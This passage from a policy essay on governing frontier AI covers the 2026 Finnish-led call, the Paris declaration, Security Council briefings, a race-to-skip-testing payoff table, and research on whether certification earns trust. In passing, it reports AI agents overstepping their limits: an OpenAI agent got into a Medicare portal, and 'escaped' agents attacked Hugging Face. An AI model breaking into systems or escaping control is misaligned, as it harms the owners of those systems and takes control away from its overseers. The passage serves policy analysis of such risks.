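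Pakistan's objection is harder to answer. If a few institutes choose the tasks and pass marks, countries with no say in those choices will still be affected by the models that pass. Giving other countries seats in the groups that update the test annexes would partly meet this objection. Without those seats, developing countries might reasonably prefer China's organisation, where they would at least be founding members.

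### The September call

On 21 September 2026, with the General Assembly's high-level week about to begin, Norway and Finland led a group of governments in publishing a one-page statement. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
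2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

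The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which notes that Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Neither the United States nor China had signed by 24 September. The statement remains open to other leaders.

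This is the closest to an official answer to Guterres, since it covers standards, evaluation and verification together. The word "mandatory" is its weak point, because the first demand is addressed to companies, and a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Only governments can do that, but the second demand, addressed to governments, is for coordination and transparency, and none of the signatories promised a law.

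The proposed institution could also convene states after a model crossed a threshold only if governments had agreed on the threshold and someone was obliged to report the crossing to the institution. This arrangement doesn't exist yet, and under present rules the developer would often be the only one to know that its model had crossed the threshold.

### The Paris declaration

France hosted the next attempt on 9 November. This time companies signed alongside governments, which explains some of the text's wording.

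The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. By 10 November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, the original six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list.

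The wording also differs. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as the areas that urgently need results. Canada's copy omits verification. It is probably an earlier draft, but a government that wanted to avoid verification could still cite it.

The table compares what the two sets of signatories accepted.

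| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | 21 countries and the European Commission (22 September) | Nine states and nine companies (10 November) |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, in companies' own protocols | No specific duty |
| Outside evaluators | Enough access to assess risks | Developers support them "where appropriate" |
| Test results | No specific duty | Non-sensitive findings published in a standard format, with a shared public repository |
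| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Aligned definitions and timely sharing, perhaps through a new mechanism |
| Models used only in-house | Not covered | Developers must be able to shut them down |
| Staff who raise concerns | Not covered | Governments offer secure, confidential channels |
| New international body | To be explored | None, but a role for the Network |

The commitments are loosest on outside checks. All the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. But the paragraph on developers qualifies their support for that evaluation with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again with "as appropriate". If the developer in the running example published its claim of "no serious help" and disclosed the risks it knew about, but declined to let an assessor in, saying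 that existing arrangements were sufficient, it would be hard to show that it had broken its commitments.

Two promises are firmer. The first is to publish results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare developers, and anyone can see whether this promise is kept. The second is to have shutdown mechanisms that cover training and internal use, where OpenAI's agent was running when it got into the Medicare portal.

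Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadline or penalty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Five states signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, which signed only in Paris, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 during its presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 would bring the United States, China, India and Brazil into the discussions, but all of them would have to agree on any final text.

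### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September, between the two declarations, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four people from outside government briefed the members. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can discuss military uses of AI, and it can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

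Yoshua Bengio asked for the most. According to Xinhua, he wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote safe-by-design AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he also called for frontier AI to be licensed. Licensing goes further than the biological testing clause, because a regulator could refuse to grant a licence.

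Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, faster incident reporting, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) quotes him saying the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

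Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest to Guterres's wording. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. In addition, he wanted global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a way to notify other countries of serious incidents.

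Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's escaped agents in July, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, which would give investigators far more information than a summary. He also said that Hugging Face used a Chinese model during the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American models. Judging safeguards only by how often they refuse requests would make that problem worse, so testers should also measure how often a model refuses legitimate defenders.

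### Why a company might want common rules

Companies usually cite competition to explain why they ask for rules they could follow voluntarily. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses a month to a rival that doesn't.

The table below gives the net gain or loss to each of two developers, in millions of dollars, using invented amounts. An extra month of testing costs a developer $20 million. Each developer that tests saves both developers $60 million each, because a disaster at one would hurt the whole industry. Releasing a month before the other is worth $200 million, all taken from the slower developer.

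| | B tests | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A +100, B +100 | A −160, B +260 |
| A doesn't | A +260, B −160 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B each earn more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So both skip them and earn nothing, when they could have earned $100 million each. A rule requiring both to test would make both better off, but a rule that bound only A would cost it $160 million. Trump fears roughly this situation between American and Chinese developers.

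The table also shows how much enforcement a rule would need. If B tests, A makes $160 million more by cheating. If an inspector has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $320 million for cheating to lose money on average. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

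Bengio told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices. He is right that nobody forces a company to skip a test, and a developer that cared more about disasters would put different numbers in the table. But a careful company that slowed down alone would still lose business to a careless one, which is a better argument for rules than for trusting companies to slow down by themselves. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call to pace AI development but stopped short of helping with the details (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026).

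Companies also have self-interested reasons to adopt a common baseline. One accepted test would replace dozens of similar ones, and a mild international rule could weaken the case for a strict national one. Rules can also keep out competitors. A $1 million audit is trivial for OpenAI but would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. The screening test would spare most small companies the full duties, and the common fund could pay the costs of the rest.

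### A UN body

The General Assembly could create a new institution by majority vote, even if the United States voted against it, and the September call is an early step toward one. That vote would give the institution enough authority to audit national testing institutes that volunteered, publish the results, and pass incident notices between governments. To inspect developers, it would need a treaty ratified by the countries where they are based.

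The UN's main advantage is that nearly every country belongs to it. Pakistan and Brazil would have the same vote as the United States, and a small country might trust a UN finding more than an American or Chinese one. Governments are also paying attention to AI now. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at September's General Debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

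But the Center on International Cooperation also points out that the inclusiveness that gives a universal process its legitimacy makes it harder for members to agree on anything of substance. A universal process would also be slow. Even with US sponsorship, the IAEA was not established until July 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. The United States would oppose a UN agency for AI from the start. Without American consent, and with China's consent untested, the agency's inspectors would have guaranteed access to very few frontier developers.

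### A coalition of willing states

A coalition needs only its own members to agree. The signatories of the September call and the Paris declaration could write a testing clause next year and bar any developer that hasn't complied from selling frontier models in their countries. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada together make up roughly a quarter of the world economy, so few developers would want to lose all four markets. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) wants governments to do this immediately, excluding companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. He also wants licensing, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

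Such a group could support serious checks on companies, though it couldn't count chips in Texas or Guizhou. It could require audits at AVERI's second level, have two institutes from the Network repeat the main tests, and share the results with countries that have no institute.

The main advantages of a coalition ban on sales are its speed and the fact that several American developers have already signed the Paris text. The most serious objection is that the ban would not affect models that aren't for sale. A developer could keep its most dangerous system in-house, in a country outside the coalition, and never ask permission. Coalition members could require developers to disclose in-house models as a condition of selling others, but they would have trouble finding out whether a company had left one off the list. Open-weight models are also hard to keep out once anyone can download them.

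The coalition would have to avoid looking like a club of rich countries. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Sierra Leone are useful members for that reason, provided they get to run tests as well as sign statements.

### An agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between only the United States and China could cover almost nine-tenths of notable models. Their interests might also coincide on a few dangers. For example, neither country gains if a lone attacker grows a pathogen with help from a chatbot, whichever country made it. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among the developments to watch after September's meetings.

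Incidents are a sensible place to begin because the two sides can exchange warnings without opening any data centres to inspection. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. The agreement had no inspectors, but each navy could see what the other's ships did, and officers met every year to review complaints. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network also leaves evidence with the victim, so a government could check at least some of the notices it received against its own records.

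Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be easy to sign but much harder to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, however they are made. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. A new ban would add little unless it came with tests of the AI models, perhaps run inside secure hardware, which so far works only for some systems.

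The two governments might also serve their own interests by agreeing on a baseline that their own developers already meet, and the other 191 UN members would have no say. A dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could quickly end the arrangement. A narrow technical agreement between agencies would probably survive such a dispute better than one that depended on the two presidents.

### Industry standards that become law

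Developers could also write the standards first and leave governments to adopt what works. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies produced the first American electrical code this way in 1897, because badly wired buildings were burning down. States and cities then wrote it into law, and committees still revise it every three years. AI safety frameworks have partly followed the same path, from voluntary commitments in Seoul to legal duties in the EU and California.

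At first only the companies have to agree, and later each legislature decides for itself. This makes it the easiest route for Washington to accept, and it also respects Brazil's autonomy. The minimum standards due under the Accord in January could be a first draft of the baseline, if the companies publish them. Auditors could check a developer against such a standard immediately, and a law could then require the audit and punish false statements. None of this would let China check an American company, or the United States check a Chinese one.

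The danger is that companies write their existing practices into a standard and governments then make it law. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. American regulators built private agencies' ratings into the rules on how much capital a bank must hold, although the companies issuing the bonds paid the agencies to rate them. Before 2008 the agencies gave their top rating to thousands of mortgage securities that later failed, and the rules had encouraged banks to rely on those ratings. A legislature that adopts an AI standard should therefore let its own testing institute change the pass marks.

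### Whether standards earn trust

Supporters of every route say common standards will build trust. Guterres wanted standards "worthy of global trust", and the Paris signatories expect independent evaluation to "enable wider adoption of AI". The evidence supports this claim, but in a way that should worry a careful regulator.

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were mechanisms such as accuracy monitoring, independent review or certification. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), a study of 302 people, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues found that a label certifying that an AI system had been audited raised participants' trust in it and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

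Those people were responding to a label, though, and had no way to judge the audit behind it. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) found in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that explanations with no real information won about as much trust as genuine ones. The public might likewise trust a worthless certificate nearly as much as a good one, and the worthless one would be cheaper.

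That seems to have happened with online privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that about 5.4% of websites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of websites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe, which they paid, was not strict enough to turn them away. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly reviews more than 1,000 times.

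How far a certificate should reassure anyone depends on how often unsafe systems get one. Suppose 90% of frontier models are safe in some respect, and an assessor passes 99% of the safe ones. If it also passes 20% of the unsafe ones, the chance that a certified model is safe is

0.90 × 0.99 / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 98%

If the assessor passes 95% of the unsafe ones, the figure is about 90%, so the public learns almost nothing from the certificate. Trust is earned when it rises with the first assessor's certificate and not with the second's, but both would issue the same label, so ordinary users can't tell the two apart without help.

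Better rules for assessors can make the label more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

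Frontier AI is harder to measure than smoke, but assessors face much the same incentives, so the experiment is good evidence for paying AI assessors from a common fund. A regulator could also publish each assessor's results in blind tests on models with hidden faults, so that few people would trust an assessor that had passed 19 out of 20 faulty models.
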